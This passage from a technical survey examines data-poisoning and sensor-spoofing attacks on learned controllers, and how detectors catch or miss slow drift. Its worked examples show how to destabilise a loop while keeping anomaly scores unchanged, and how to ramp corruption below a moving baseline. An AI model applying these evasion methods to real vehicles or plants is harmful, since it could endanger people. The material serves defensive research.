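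An attacker may want the designer to compute a particular wrong controller. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems*, King, Do and Chen (2023) studied a designer who estimates the dynamics from recorded states and commands, then computes the LQR gain. Their attacker knows the whole learning process and alters only the recorded states. In a simulated system with four states, one entry of the gain should have been about 4.7. The attacker wanted 9.36, and the designer computed 9.22 from the altered records.

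To achieve this, the attacker had to make the dynamics look very different. In the learned model, the coefficient for the fourth state's effect on its own rate of change rose from 0.11 to 2.57. An engineer with even a rough physical model might question an increase of more than twentyfold.

These results depend on numerical searches for particular systems. In April 2026, Digge and colleagues proved a more general result in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*. Their attacker can read the full record and alter the states in it, but knows neither the system's dynamics nor the method the designer will use. The theorem covers every controller of the form u = Kx that would stabilise the system described by the altered data. It requires the commands in the original experiment to vary enough to determine the dynamics, a condition called persistent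 excitation.

The one-state car is enough to show why the proof works. Suppose the altered record describes a car that follows

$$x(k+1) = (1+\delta)\,x(k) + u(k)$$

The designer chooses K so that the apparent factor, g = 1 + δ + K, lies between −1 and 1. The true factor is 1 + K, or

$$g - \delta$$

If δ is at least 2 or at most −2, no permitted g can bring the true factor back between −1 and 1. In a system with several states, the eigenvalues take the place of the factor. Each shifts by the same δ, so they all end up outside the stable range.

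Digge and colleagues also proved that a uniform shift smaller than 2 cannot guarantee instability. With δ = 1.5, for example, a designer who chose an apparent factor of 0.75 would get a true factor of −0.75, which is stable. But the designer who wants 0.1 would get −1.4, which is unstable. For that designer, any shift above 1.1 or below −0.9 causes instability.

The false states fit a single linear model perfectly, so a designer who checks only whether the records agree with each other will find nothing wrong. But anyone who knew the machine was a car would reject the records, because they describe a speed error that, without any command, changes sign at every step when δ = −2 and triples at every step when δ = 2.

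The paper's simulation used a standard model of a chemical reactor and a record of only 15 steps. The design software reported a stable loop, but the true loop diverged. The attack also worked with moderate measurement noise, though heavier noise required a larger shift. The false states grew exponentially and differed visibly from the true ones within a few steps, so plotting them against any independent measurement would have exposed them. The paper suggests that an attacker who could estimate which directions lie closest to instability might need a smaller change, but leaves this to future work.

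The proofs cover a single alteration, but their formula suggests what would happen if δ rose a little at each retraining. If a designer always aimed for a factor of 0.1 and the records shifted by a further 0.1 every month, the loop would be stable for ten months and reach the edge of stability in the eleventh. By then, the record would describe a car whose speed error more than doubles at each step if left uncorrected. Comparing it with the first month's record would clearly show the change.

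### Attacks that leave the stored records alone

A data-driven predictive controller keeps a library of recorded trajectories instead of reducing its data to a gain. At each step, it matches the library against the latest readings and combines parts of it to plan the next commands. In *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who leaves the library intact and alters only the latest readings. The attacker knows every setting of the controller but can change the readings by only a limited fraction of their size.

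In a simulation, the controller flew a quadrotor drone in a circle. Deliberately chosen alterations to the records caused more than ten times the position error of random alterations of the same size. A simpler system of two masses on springs was less sensitive to the alterations. The paper does not prove that the attack makes a system unstable.

This attack is closer to sensor spoofing than to the poisoning mentioned in the paper's title. The controller uses only the last six readings, and no false data enters the library. Once the attacker stops, the false readings drop out of use after six samples, about a quarter of a second for the drone.

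An attacker can also corrupt the learning without falsifying any reading. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reaches this result in a setting where the learner is the adversary. An outsider watches an aircraft to learn how best to disturb it. The defender, who knows the aircraft's dynamics, adds feedback during the observation, so the outsider accurately measures an aircraft that is temporarily behaving differently. The deception does not depend on which learning algorithm the outsider uses, because the aircraft's behavior itself has changed.

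In simulation, two published learning algorithms both converged to the weakened attack the defender had predicted. Nine of the ten numbers in the attack's gain were less than 28% of what the outsider would have learned without deception. At one setting, the attack learned without deception made the aircraft unstable, but the one learned under deception did not.

Fotiadis and colleagues point out that an attacker can use the same mathematics against an ordinary controller that is learning to stabilise a machine. The attacker must know the machine's dynamics. The guarantee that a best deception exists holds only if the controller can push the machine in every direction the attacker can.

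In the one-state car, suppose the attacker adds a push of −0.9x at every step while the designer collects data. The error then shrinks to a tenth at each step without any command, so the designer concludes that no control is needed and sets K = 0. The loop performs as designed until the attacker stops pushing, and after that nothing corrects the error. A lead car that kept adjusting its speed to restore the gap could have a similar effect on a cruise controller that learned while following it. A test drive would reveal the fault only if the lead car was absent.

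### An adaptive controller with a poisoned database

*Regret Bounds for LQ Adaptive Control Under Database Attacks (Extended Version)* (Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort, 2020) is the theoretical work closest to gradual poisoning, because its controller continues to learn while it runs. The controller computes each command from an accurate live reading of the state, but it estimates the dynamics from copies of those readings stored in a database. The attacker can alter the copies, within a limit. Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort have in mind robots and plants that store their data in the cloud, where stealing a password may be easier than gaining access to a sensor. They chose this attack because it separates the effect of learning the wrong dynamics from the effect of misreading the present state.

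This attacker can rewrite old records, unlike the one in Kloft and Laskov's proofs, so keeping all past data does not make the learner's model harder to shift.

The controller follows a method that Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári published in 2011. It estimates the dynamics by least squares and calculates a confidence set, a range of possible dynamics that contains the true ones with a chosen probability. It then selects the dynamics in that set with the lowest predicted cost and uses the LQR gain for them. Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the optimistic choice is wrong, new unaltered records will contradict it.

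With one unknown parameter, the confidence set is an interval. In the car example, let y_s be the recorded change in x at step s, equal to bu_s plus random noise. The estimate is

$$\hat b_t = \frac{\sum_s u_s y_s}{V_t}, \qquad V_t = \lambda + \sum_s u_s^2$$

where λ is a small constant that keeps the first estimates from being erratic. The interval is

$$|\hat b_t - b| \le \sqrt{\frac{\beta_t}{V_t}}$$

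V_t grows with every command, whereas β_t, which allows for noise, grows only logarithmically. The interval therefore shrinks as data accumulates.

Suppose the true b is 1 and the attacker edits every record so that b looks like 0.9. The estimate settles near 0.9, and the interval narrows around it. With noise and commands of average size 1, λ = 1, a prior limit of 2 on b and a permitted error of 5%, the formula for β_t gives an interval of about 0.72 to 1.08 after 1,000 records, which still contains the true value. After 10,000 records the interval is 0.84 to 0.96, so the controller rules out the true value with high confidence. The interval first excludes the true value after about 3,300 records, or about 14,000 if the attacker shifts b by only 0.05.

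Losing the true value is not necessarily dangerous. In this example the most optimistic value is the largest one, because a stronger response to each command would achieve the same result with less effort. The controller would choose 0.96, and under the earlier design rule the true factor would be 0.06, which is excellent. The danger begins when the attacker pushes the whole interval towards 0.45.

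Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort's remedy is to widen the confidence set by an allowance for the attack. If the false part of each recorded change has a root-mean-square size of at most ε, the interval for one parameter becomes

$$|\hat b_t - b| \le \frac{\sqrt{\beta_t} + \varepsilon\sqrt{t}}{\sqrt{V_t}}$$

With ε = 0.1, the interval after 10,000 records is about 0.74 to 1.06 and contains the true value again. The designer has to know ε in advance, and an attacker who exceeds it can push the true value out of the interval as before.

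As long as the interval contains the true b, the optimistic choice is never below it, and the table above shows that overestimating b makes the loop slow instead of unstable. The widened interval therefore protects stability in this example, but it makes the car more sluggish even when nobody attacks. With clean records, the controller would choose about 1.16 instead of 1.06, and each step would leave 22% of the error instead of 15%. When a system has several unknown parameters, the optimistic choice may not be the cautious one, so this result does not automatically carry over.

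### What the remedy costs in regret

Theorists measure a learning controller's performance by its regret, which *Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2019) defines in the usual way as the controller's total cost over T steps, minus T times the steady cost of the best controller that could be built with complete knowledge of the system. With clean data, the regret of the 2011 method grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average extra cost per step falls towards zero. If regret grew in proportion to T, the extra cost per step would never go away.

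Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort found that performance can degrade rapidly under attack, and they state that their modified estimator restores a guarantee of sub-linear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T. The main term in the clean-data bound is proportional to √β_T times √T. In the one-parameter version, a lasting attack adds ε√T to √β_T, so the bound grows at least as fast as T. The bound stays sub-linear only if the sum of the squared falsifications grows more slowly than the number of records. An attack that stops or fades meets this condition, but one that adds the same small error to every record for years does not.

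Regret is also a poor measure of danger. A controller that is always slightly too sluggish has linear regret, although a passenger might never notice. Sub-linear regret still allows a few violent errors early on, and in a car one of them could cause a crash.

### When the closed loop corrects a false estimate

Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort describe two opposite expectations about an attack on a learning controller. One is that a false estimate produces wrong commands, which drive the system further from its target. The other is that the controller keeps receiving new measurements, which might correct the estimate if the attack is limited. The outcome depends on what the controller can learn from those measurements.

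A controller that believes b = 0.5 uses the gain −1.8 and expects each step to leave a tenth of the error. It observes a factor of −0.8 instead. If it knows that the error would otherwise stay constant from one step to the next, this observation alone shows that b = 1. Now suppose it is also unsure of that, and has to learn both numbers in

$$x(k+1) = a\,x(k) + b\,u(k)$$

With u = −1.8x, the records determine only the combination a − 1.8b, which is −0.8 for both the true pair (a, b) = (1, 1) and the false pair (0.1, 0.5). A controller that settled on the false pair would calculate that it needed no control and set its gain to zero. The error would then stop shrinking, which would show that a = 1. Together, the two gains give two equations, which determine both a and b. A controller that never varied its gain or its commands could keep a false pair indefinitely.

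*Minimal Expected Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (Jedra and Proutiere, 2022) shows how this ambiguity affects a controller's regret when the data are clean. If both the system's dynamics and its response to commands are unknown, the smallest achievable regret over T steps grows as √T. If only the dynamics are unknown, it grows as log T, and the same is true if only the response to commands is unknown, under a mild condition. Over a million steps, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14. A vehicle maker that can determine one of the two from physics therefore makes unaltered driving data far more informative and leaves an attacker fewer false explanations that fit the data.

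The rate of correction also depends on how the false estimate makes the car behave. Suppose only b is unknown and an attacker has stopped after adding 10,000 false records with commands of average size 1. Least squares weights each record by its squared command. If the false records put b at 0.5, the car oscillates, and with noise of size 1 the squared commands average 9. After about 1,100 true records, the true data has as much total weight as the false data. The estimate moves to 0.75, and the true factor improves from −0.8 to −0.2.

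If the false records put b at 2, the controller issues small commands, and their squares average only 0.29. It then takes about 34,000 true records to move the estimate halfway back. Overestimation, the error that weakens braking, lasts about thirty times longer than underestimation in this example because small commands provide little information about b. The simple braking estimator described earlier would not show this difference, since it gives every braking event the same weight.

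To avoid frequent switching, the 2011 method recomputes its gain only when the information in its records, measured by the determinant of a matrix, has doubled. With one parameter, this means V_t has to double. In the two examples, the controller would keep its faulty gain for all 1,100 or 34,000 steps.

If the attack continues, the attacker can alter the new records too, because they pass through the same database. A limit on the absolute size of each alteration then helps the defender. To hold the estimate at 0.5 while the car oscillates, the attacker needs alterations with a root-mean-square size of 1.5, compared with 0.45 under the calm commands of a correctly tuned loop. But if the attacker scales each alteration to the size of the command, as a miscalibrated sensor would, the alterations work as well on large commands as on small ones, and the oscillation does not correct the estimate.

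The stored commands offer another way to correct the altered readings, because the controller computes each command as Kx from an accurate live reading of the state x. In the one-state car, dividing a stored command by the gain K recovers the reading that the attacker replaced. With several states and only one or two commands, this method recovers only part of the state. It fails if the attacker can also edit the stored commands.

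## Proofs about when slow corruption can be detected

An attacker who can shift what a controller learns must also avoid detection. A detector for an adaptive controller has to check readings as they arrive, whereas an engineer designing a data-driven controller can examine the whole record before computing the gains. The proofs below cover both situations, but only for idealised systems, and none models a car whose brakes wear.

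### Residuals and two ways to test them

Most detectors work with the residual, the difference between what a model predicts and what a sensor measures. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, compare two standard tests. Both start by squaring the residual and dividing by the variance that noise alone would give it. For one sensor with residual r_k and normal variance σ², this gives

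$$z_k = \frac{r_k^2}{\sigma^2}$$

which averages 1 when nothing is wrong.

The chi-squared test raises an alarm whenever a single z_k exceeds a threshold. With Gaussian noise, a threshold of 10.8 produces one false alarm per thousand readings. The test checks each reading separately, so an attacker who controls the sensor and knows the model can hold the residual just under 3.3 standard deviations indefinitely without raising an alarm.

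The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence:

$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + z_k - b)$$

The detector raises an alarm when the sum S_k exceeds a threshold, then resets the sum to zero. The allowance b must be larger than 1, or noise alone would push the sum to the threshold. With b = 1.5, any residual that stays above about 1.2 standard deviations makes the sum grow until it triggers the alarm. This reduces the largest bias an attacker can maintain indefinitely without an alarm from 3.3 standard deviations to about 1.2.

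### False alarms against delay

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, use exact formulas for this trade-off. Their cumulative-sum test looks for a constant shift of known size μ, measured in standard deviations of the noise. With threshold h, the average time to a false alarm is

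$$F = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(e^{h}-h-1\right)$$

and the average delay before the test detects a real shift is

$$D = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(e^{-h}+h-1\right)$$

The average number of readings between false alarms, F, grows exponentially with the alarm threshold h, whereas the detection delay D grows roughly in proportion to h. A test that gives one false alarm per 10,000 readings needs about 49 readings to detect a shift of half a standard deviation. Making false alarms ten times rarer requires only 18 more readings.

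The defender faces a much worse tradeoff when shifts are small. The table keeps F at 10,000. The formulas are for continuous monitoring, so the figures are approximate for readings taken at intervals.

| Constant shift, in standard deviations | Average delay, in readings | Shift multiplied by delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 25 |
| 0.03 | 2,560 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 5,640 | 56 |
| 0.001 | 9,370 | 9 |

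In the last row, the alarm comes barely sooner than a false alarm would have anyway. The right-hand column roughly measures the damage done before detection, and it peaks at a shift of about 0.03.

Lorden's classical result is that the delay in detecting a shift of fixed size grows only as the logarithm of F, the average time between false alarms. Ramtin and colleagues proved that an attacker who knows F can do much more damage by choosing a shift proportional to 1/√F. The delay then grows in proportion to F, and the damage grows as √F. A designer who makes false alarms a hundred times rarer therefore allows about ten times the damage. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, extended the analysis to readings taken at discrete times with Gaussian or exponential noise.

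These attackers make one small, constant change, whereas gradual poisoning keeps growing. Whether a detector detects gradual poisoning depends mostly on what it compares the readings with.

### Why a moving reference misses a ramp

Suppose the detector compares each reading x_k with a baseline m, and then moves the baseline a fraction α of the way to the new reading:

$$r_k = x_k - m_{k-1}, \qquad m_k = m_{k-1} + \alpha r_k$$

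If an attacker raises the readings by s at every step, the next residual is the old one, less the part that the baseline has caught up, plus s:

$$r_{k+1} = (1-\alpha)\,r_k + s$$

The residual stops growing when αr = s, so it settles at s/α.

With α = 0.01, an alarm threshold of 0.5 and a ramp of 0.004 per step, the residual climbs to 0.4 and stays there. After 1,000 steps the readings are wrong by 4, eight times the threshold, and the detector has raised no alarm. With a fixed reference, it would have raised one after about 125 steps. Any ramp slower than 0.005 per step goes undetected with the moving reference, however long it lasts.

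The braking estimator from the start of this report updates b̂ with this formula, so a check against the current estimate compares new readings with a moving reference. At 0.004 m/s² per braking, an attacker could raise a fully loaded delivery vehicle's readings from 3 to 6 m/s², the correct value for an empty one, in 750 brakings.

Noise makes the attack harder than this arithmetic suggests. If the noise in the readings has a standard deviation of 0.1, a residual averaging 0.4 crosses the alarm level about once in six readings. The attacker has to slow the ramp to, say, 0.001 per step, which leaves an average residual of 0.1 and causes about one alarm in 32,000 readings. A cumulative sum of the residuals, with an allowance of 0.15 subtracted at each step, would soon catch the faster ramp but not the slower one. The slower ramp still reaches a total of 4, but it takes 4,000 steps instead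 of 1,000.

*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) identifies which changes escape a detector that compares two windows of data, assuming there is no noise and the slightest difference raises an alarm. With two adjacent sliding windows of equal length, only patterns that repeat exactly once per window escape. A ramp does not repeat, so this ideal detector would always catch it. Every comparison shows a difference of s times the window length, which for a window of 100 steps is the same 0.4 as before. A real detector can miss the ramp because its readings are noisy and its alarm threshold therefore has to be above zero.

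The same theorem shows weaknesses in other kinds of reference. A fixed reference misses a pattern that repeats once per window, provided the pattern's average equals the reference average. A reference that grows to include all past data misses anything that happens before the first comparison, provided the data then stay at the average of that first period. An attacker who is present while engineers record the baseline therefore doesn't need to introduce the corruption gradually.

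The same problem occurs in surgical robotics. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) notes that a detector working on short windows will miss a slow enough injection, no matter how much deviation builds up. Its remedy is a second test that rechecks the calibration about once an hour.

### What a fixed reference costs

A fixed reference limits the total shift instead of its speed, but the limit also applies to legitimate changes. Suppose the 300 kg delivery vehicle has a reference of 6 m/s², measured when empty, and the alarm is set to a shift of 0.5 m/s². About 27 kg of cargo is enough to set off the alarm, which continues until the cargo is removed. An alarm level of 3 m/s², wide enough for a full load, would let the ramp of 0.004 m/s² per braking go undetected for 750 brakings.

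The moving reference also performs badly when the load changes for legitimate reasons. When someone fully loads the empty vehicle, the residual jumps to 3 m/s² and takes about 180 brakings to fall below 0.5 m/s². This triggers repeated false alarms, even though the attack triggers none.

*Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on recordings from SWaT, a water-treatment test plant, with thresholds set to flag 1% of normal training data. In the later test recording, four of the five flagged between 78% and 80% of the normal readings. Across fifteen combinations of detector and dataset, updating the detectors' reference for normal operation improved the separation of attacks from normal operation in four and worsened it in eleven. Data from a long attack could enter the updated reference even when the software paused updates during periods of frequent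 alarms.

One compromise is to let the baseline move but keep it out of date. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024), a study of ship motors, uses a baseline that lags four hours behind the readings. An overheating fault like the one it analysed goes from onset to catastrophic failure in about two hours, so the baseline cannot absorb the fault in time. For a ramp, a lag of L steps raises the settled residual to

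$$\frac{s}{\alpha} + sL$$

With α = 0.01 and L = 500, a ramp has to stay below about 0.0008 per step to avoid an alarm at 0.5, which is about one sixth of the previous limit. This helps against a fault with a known timescale, but an attacker can avoid the alarm by taking six times as long to make the same change.

*Q-TRACE* (2026) detects attacks on quantum key distribution, which uses single particles of light to exchange encryption keys. It uses both moving and fixed references. Comparisons with the moving references cancel slow, benign drift, and comparisons with the fixed ones eventually detect an attack that grows too slowly for the moving ones to catch. But benign drift also accumulates in the fixed comparisons, so they need higher thresholds, which make them less sensitive.

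If legitimate changes follow a known cycle, the designer can choose a detection window to match it. Hinder and colleagues tried this when looking for a leak in a water network, where demand follows a weekly cycle. Their detector flagged weekends when it used one-day windows, but mainly flagged the leak when it used one-week windows. A delivery vehicle's load may also follow a weekly cycle, but its brake wear does not.

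### Testing a stored record

An engineer with a complete record can fit one model to all of it, so an attacker has no moving baseline to shift gradually. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2023) studies which statistical tests expose poisoning in this setting, where the engineer uses least squares to estimate how the next state depends on the present state and the command.

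One attack replaces the recorded commands with random numbers that have the same distribution. Nothing about the false commands looks odd on its own. But they have no connection with how the machine moved, so the estimated effect of a command falls towards zero. Russo's answer is an F-test, which asks whether knowing the commands improves the prediction at all. Let R₁ be the sum of squared residuals from a model without the commands, R₂ the sum from a model with them, and N the number of records. For one state and one command, the test statistic is

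$$Z = (N-3)\,\frac{R_1-R_2}{R_2}$$

In an example with 1,000 records and a true command effect of 0.5, Z was about 233 for the clean data and 0.15 for the poisoned data. Values below about 3.9 are consistent with commands that have no effect.

The F-test checks whether the brakes have any effect, so it is of little use against a subtler attack. If the false data made the effect look like 0.45 instead of 0.5, Z would still be around 200 and the data would easily pass the test.

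Russo's other main test looks at the total size of the residuals. Suppose the attacker adds Δx_t to each recorded state of a machine that follows x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) plus noise. The apparent noise then gains an extra part:

$$\Delta x_{t+1} - a\,\Delta x_t$$

If the attacker chose the alterations without regard to the noise, they make the residuals larger on average, or at best leave them unchanged. Even small alterations can be detected. In Russo's simulations, the test easily exposed some attacks that changed the data only slightly, although these were designed to produce large residuals. Each false value also enters two successive residuals, so it can create a correlation between neighbouring residuals that clean noise would not have.

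A slow ramp largely avoids this. For the one-state car used earlier, a = 1, and a ramp of s per step adds only s to each residual. With s = 0.004, the speed readings are wrong by 4 after 1,000 steps, but each residual has changed by only 0.004. If a were 0.7, the state would decay towards zero without any command, and the amount added to the residual would have grown to 1.2. Cars hold their speed well, which makes this kind of ramp harder to detect. It also does little harm, because a ramp unrelated to the commands hardly affects the estimate of b. To change that estimate, the attacker has to correlate the error in the readings with the commands.

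Russo then designed an attack that maximises the error in the estimate while limiting the change in each of these statistics. The attacker altered 500 records of a four-state system, which meant choosing 2,504 numbers. The estimates moved substantially, and the tests showed no anomaly. However, the attacker had all the data in advance, and someone tampering with a car's readings as they arrive would not. Russo recommends combining prior knowledge of the machine with tests that do not depend on that knowledge, because the knowledge may be wrong.

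### A distortion that leaves the score unchanged

In October 2026, Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, asked what an attacker can do without seeing the data in advance. The designer records states x_t and commands u_t, checks the record with an anomaly score, and then computes a controller. The score is the lowest total residual that any permitted model can achieve:

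$$S = \inf_{A_c,\,B_c}\;\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} e_t^{T} W^{-1} e_t, \qquad e_t = x_{t+1} - A_c x_t - B_c u_t$$

W is the covariance of the noise, so weighting by W⁻¹ scales each residual relative to normal noise. The designer's prior knowledge determines which matrices A_c and B_c are permitted. If even the best permitted pair fits badly, S exceeds a threshold and the designer rejects the record.

The attacker intercepts each state reading and replaces it with

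$$\tilde{x}_t = M_t x_t + c_t$$

where M_t and c_t may change from one step to the next. The commands stay as they are. Because the readings have yet to arrive, Tsuboi and colleagues require a distortion that leaves S exactly the same on every possible record. They proved that, when the designer knows nothing about B and the permitted set of A is broad enough, a distortion does this if and only if it meets three conditions:

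- M_t is the same matrix M at every step, and c_t is always zero.
- M preserves the size of the noise: MᵀW⁻¹M = W⁻¹.
- Replacing A with MAM⁻¹ turns permitted models into permitted models, and never turns a forbidden one into a permitted one.

It is easy to see why such a distortion works. Multiplying the true equation of motion by M gives

$$\tilde{x}_{t+1} = (MAM^{-1})\,\tilde{x}_t + (MB)\,u_t + M w_t$$

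where w_t is the noise. The false record describes a different but perfectly regular machine. Every model of the true record has a counterpart for the false one with residuals of the same size, so the best fit is equally good.

The harder half of the proof constructs records in which every other distortion can be detected. A constant offset, for example, is detectable because a machine with zero state and zero command must stay at zero. The attacker's offset makes some nonzero state look like zero, and under zero command the next reading will generally be nonzero.

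Corruption that changes over time can be detected because one model has to fit every step. Suppose the true state is 1 throughout, there is no command, and the attacker multiplies the readings by 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and so on. The ratio between successive readings is 1.0100 and then 1.0099, and no single A produces both. The attacker could keep the ratio constant by increasing the multiplier by 1% of its current value at each step. The designer can detect this with a record that repeats the same command, because the measured response to that command also grows by 1% at each step, and no single B fits.

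With only one state, the condition on the noise reduces to M² = 1. The only distortion left is M = −1, which reverses the sign of every reading. In the one-state car, the designer learns from the reversed record that

$$x(k+1) = x(k) - u(k)$$

and, wanting each step to leave a tenth of the error, chooses K = 0.9 instead of −0.9. On the real car each step multiplies the error by 1.9. After five steps it is about 25 times its original size. The same reversal happens in LQR design generally: replacing B with −B turns the gain K into −K.

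An engineer who knows that braking slows the car would reject this record, but the theorem excludes such knowledge by allowing any B. With more states, the attacker can also use matrices that rotate the readings and mix, for example, position with speed. A designer who knows that speed is the rate of change of position can catch many of these too.

### The suspension simulation

Tsuboi and colleagues tested the attack on a standard suspension model with four states and two commands. The record had 15 steps and no noise, and the designer allowed every possible A and B. The attacker, who knew the true system and the design method, searched the permitted matrices for the one that produced the largest spectral radius.

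| Alteration | Spectral radius | Anomaly score | Total size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.924 | | 0 |
| Score-preserving attack | 2.674 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 23.2 |
| Earlier method, large change | 1.234 | 22,100 | 21.4 |
| Earlier method, small change | 1.143 | 3,010 | 1.5 |
| Random noise | 0.948 | 60,200 | 16.4 |

A spectral radius of 2.674 means that some disturbances grow by a factor of more than 2.5 at each step. For comparison, if the noise were the size the score assumes, a clean record of this length would score about 36, and a threshold of 59 would produce one false alarm per hundred records. The earlier method failed that test badly, even with the small change.

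The score-preserving attack needed large alterations to stay undetected. When the search also penalised the size of the change, a total change of 15.6 still made the loop unstable (spectral radius 1.657), but a total of 9.0 left it stable (0.990). The earlier method destabilised the loop with a change of 1.5. An engineer with even a rough independent copy of the readings would find the score-preserving attack much easier to spot than the earlier one.

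### How much of a trace a gradual attack leaves

An attacker can defeat a moving reference by corrupting the data slowly. But a distortion that grows from zero varies with time, so by the theorem it must change the score on at least some records. An engineer who fits one model to a whole year of data may therefore catch a distortion that a day-by-day detector would miss.

How much this helps depends on the size of the trace. Suppose an attacker makes the effect b in the one-state car appear to fall evenly from 1 to 0.9 over 10,000 data points, with commands and noise both of average size 1. No single b fits the whole record, and the misfit adds about 8 to the score. The score of a clean record varies by about 141 from one recording to another, so an increase of 8 is too small to detect. Fitting the two halves of the record separately works far better, because the estimates of b are about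 0.975 and 0.925, which differ by 2.5 standard errors.

The theorem also demands more of the attacker than most alarms do. It requires an unchanged score, whereas the designer's alarm responds only to a high one. Suppose the attacker shrinks the speed readings evenly from full size to 40% over a long recording. The noise shrinks with the readings, while the changing scale adds some misfit. Compared with a clean record, the average squared residual is multiplied by about

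$$0.52 + 0.03\left(\frac{u}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

where u is the average size of the commands and σ that of the noise. If they are equal, the score falls by almost half and no alarm sounds. It rises above normal only if the commands are more than four times as large as the noise. Russo's residual test has a lower limit as well as an upper one and would flag the fall. The damage is modest if the designer weights all records equally, since the learned b is then about 0.7 and the loop stays stable. A designer who used only the latest records would learn a value near 0.4, and the resulting controller would be unstable once it received true readings.

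Knowledge of the true system gives the attacker another way out. In Tsuboi and colleagues' setting, each false reading depends only on the present true one. An attacker who knows A and B and can also see the commands can calculate the noise w_t in each true reading and insert it into a simulation of a different machine:

$$\tilde{x}_{t+1} = A'\tilde{x}_t + B'u_t + w_t$$

If the simulation starts from the true state, the false readings start out correct and gradually drift from the true values. The false model never changes, and its residuals are exactly the real noise. A designer with no restrictions on A and B would find nothing wrong with such a record, however it was divided. The theorem does not cover this attack because the false readings depend on earlier commands and states.

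The result also assumes that the designer's prior knowledge is weak enough that the permitted models never all agree on how any given state develops. A car model that includes position breaks this assumption, because in every sensible model a car's position affects only its next position. Adding a constant to every position reading then leaves the score unchanged, although the theorem would rule out such an offset if its assumptions held. The offset is harmless unless the controller needs the absolute position.

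### One record from two different machines

When the prior knowledge is weak enough, no test can detect the corruption. Shinohara and colleagues prove that a dataset alone is not enough to confirm that it is unpoisoned. They construct two machines that are identical except that one sensor on the second reads its usual value plus some multiple of another sensor's value. If an attacker subtracts that multiple from the altered sensor's stored readings, the second machine's poisoned record exactly matches the first machine's unpoisoned record. A program that receives only the record must therefore classify both the same way.

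Extra sensors and a guarantee that the attacker has reached only a few of them help detect slow corruption if the engineer knows how the sensors relate to the machine, for instance that wheel speed and GPS speed should agree. Neither helps a method that has to learn those relations from the suspect data.

Suppose one car's braking parameter really rises from 6 to 6.6 m/s² over a year because the car carries less and less cargo. An attacker could impose the same series of readings on a car with a constant load, and the two records would be identical. A detector with a fixed reference and a tight threshold would flag both cars, while one with a moving reference would flag neither. Telling the cars apart requires information that the attacker has not altered, such as a service log, a weighing, or a measured stop on a known surface.

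Each such source reduces the range of false changes that could pass as genuine. If the delivery vehicle had a load sensor accurate to 10 kg, engineers could predict the cargo's effect on the fully loaded braking value to within about 0.05 m/s², instead of accepting any value between 3 and 6 m/s². An attacker would then have to imitate the effects of brake wear, temperature or the road surface, which are harder to measure.

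## Tests of detectors against gradual drift

The proofs about detection assume noise whose statistics never change. Many practical detectors instead rely on a neural network that predicts the next sensor readings, and nobody can calculate in advance how slow a drift must be for such a detector to miss it. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, measured this on simulated walking robots. This is the most direct experiment on slow drift, but it involves no vehicle, and nothing in it learns during the attack.

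### Four robots and three kinds of detector

Hong used four standard robots from the physics simulator MuJoCo: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and the four-legged Ant. Through trial and error, each robot learned a policy, the function that turns its sensor readings into joint commands. A second neural network learned to predict the robot's next readings from its current readings and command. All the detectors monitor the squared residual of that prediction.

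Each run lasts 1,000 steps. Hong left the first 300 alone and then added a false offset to the velocity readings. In the linear version, the offset after t steps of drift is εt, so it keeps growing. In the oscillating version it is

$$\varepsilon \sin(2\pi \cdot 0.01\,t)$$

which repeats every 100 steps. Hong tried 16 values of the intensity ε, from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 episodes for each condition.

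The first kind of detector keeps a running average of the squared residual and raises an alarm when that average stays more than z standard deviations above its normal level for W steps in a row. The second measures how much the squared residual varies within a 50-step window. The third checks whether the unsmoothed squared residual exceeds the 95th or 99th percentile of its normal values within a five-step window. All three use a fixed reference for "normal", taken from the period before the drift.

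### A sharp threshold, and what moves it

With linear drift, the detection rate rose from almost 0% to almost 100% over a narrow range of ε. The table gives the range of thresholds for the first kind of detector and the offset that linear drift at the threshold would reach after 700 steps.

| Robot | Normal prediction error | Threshold ε | Offset after 700 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.2–2.8 |
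| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.2–2.1 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | 4.9–8.4 |

The ranges are wide because the threshold depends on the detector's settings. For each robot, Hong fitted a formula in which the threshold is proportional to

$$z^{\alpha}\,W^{\beta}$$

For HalfCheetah, α is 0.43, so doubling z raises the threshold by about a third. For Ant, α is 1.35, and doubling z multiplies it by more than two and a half, because Ant's normal errors include more extreme values. The formula fits three of the robots well, but no single version fits all four, so an engineer could not tune a detector on one machine and assume it would work as well on another.

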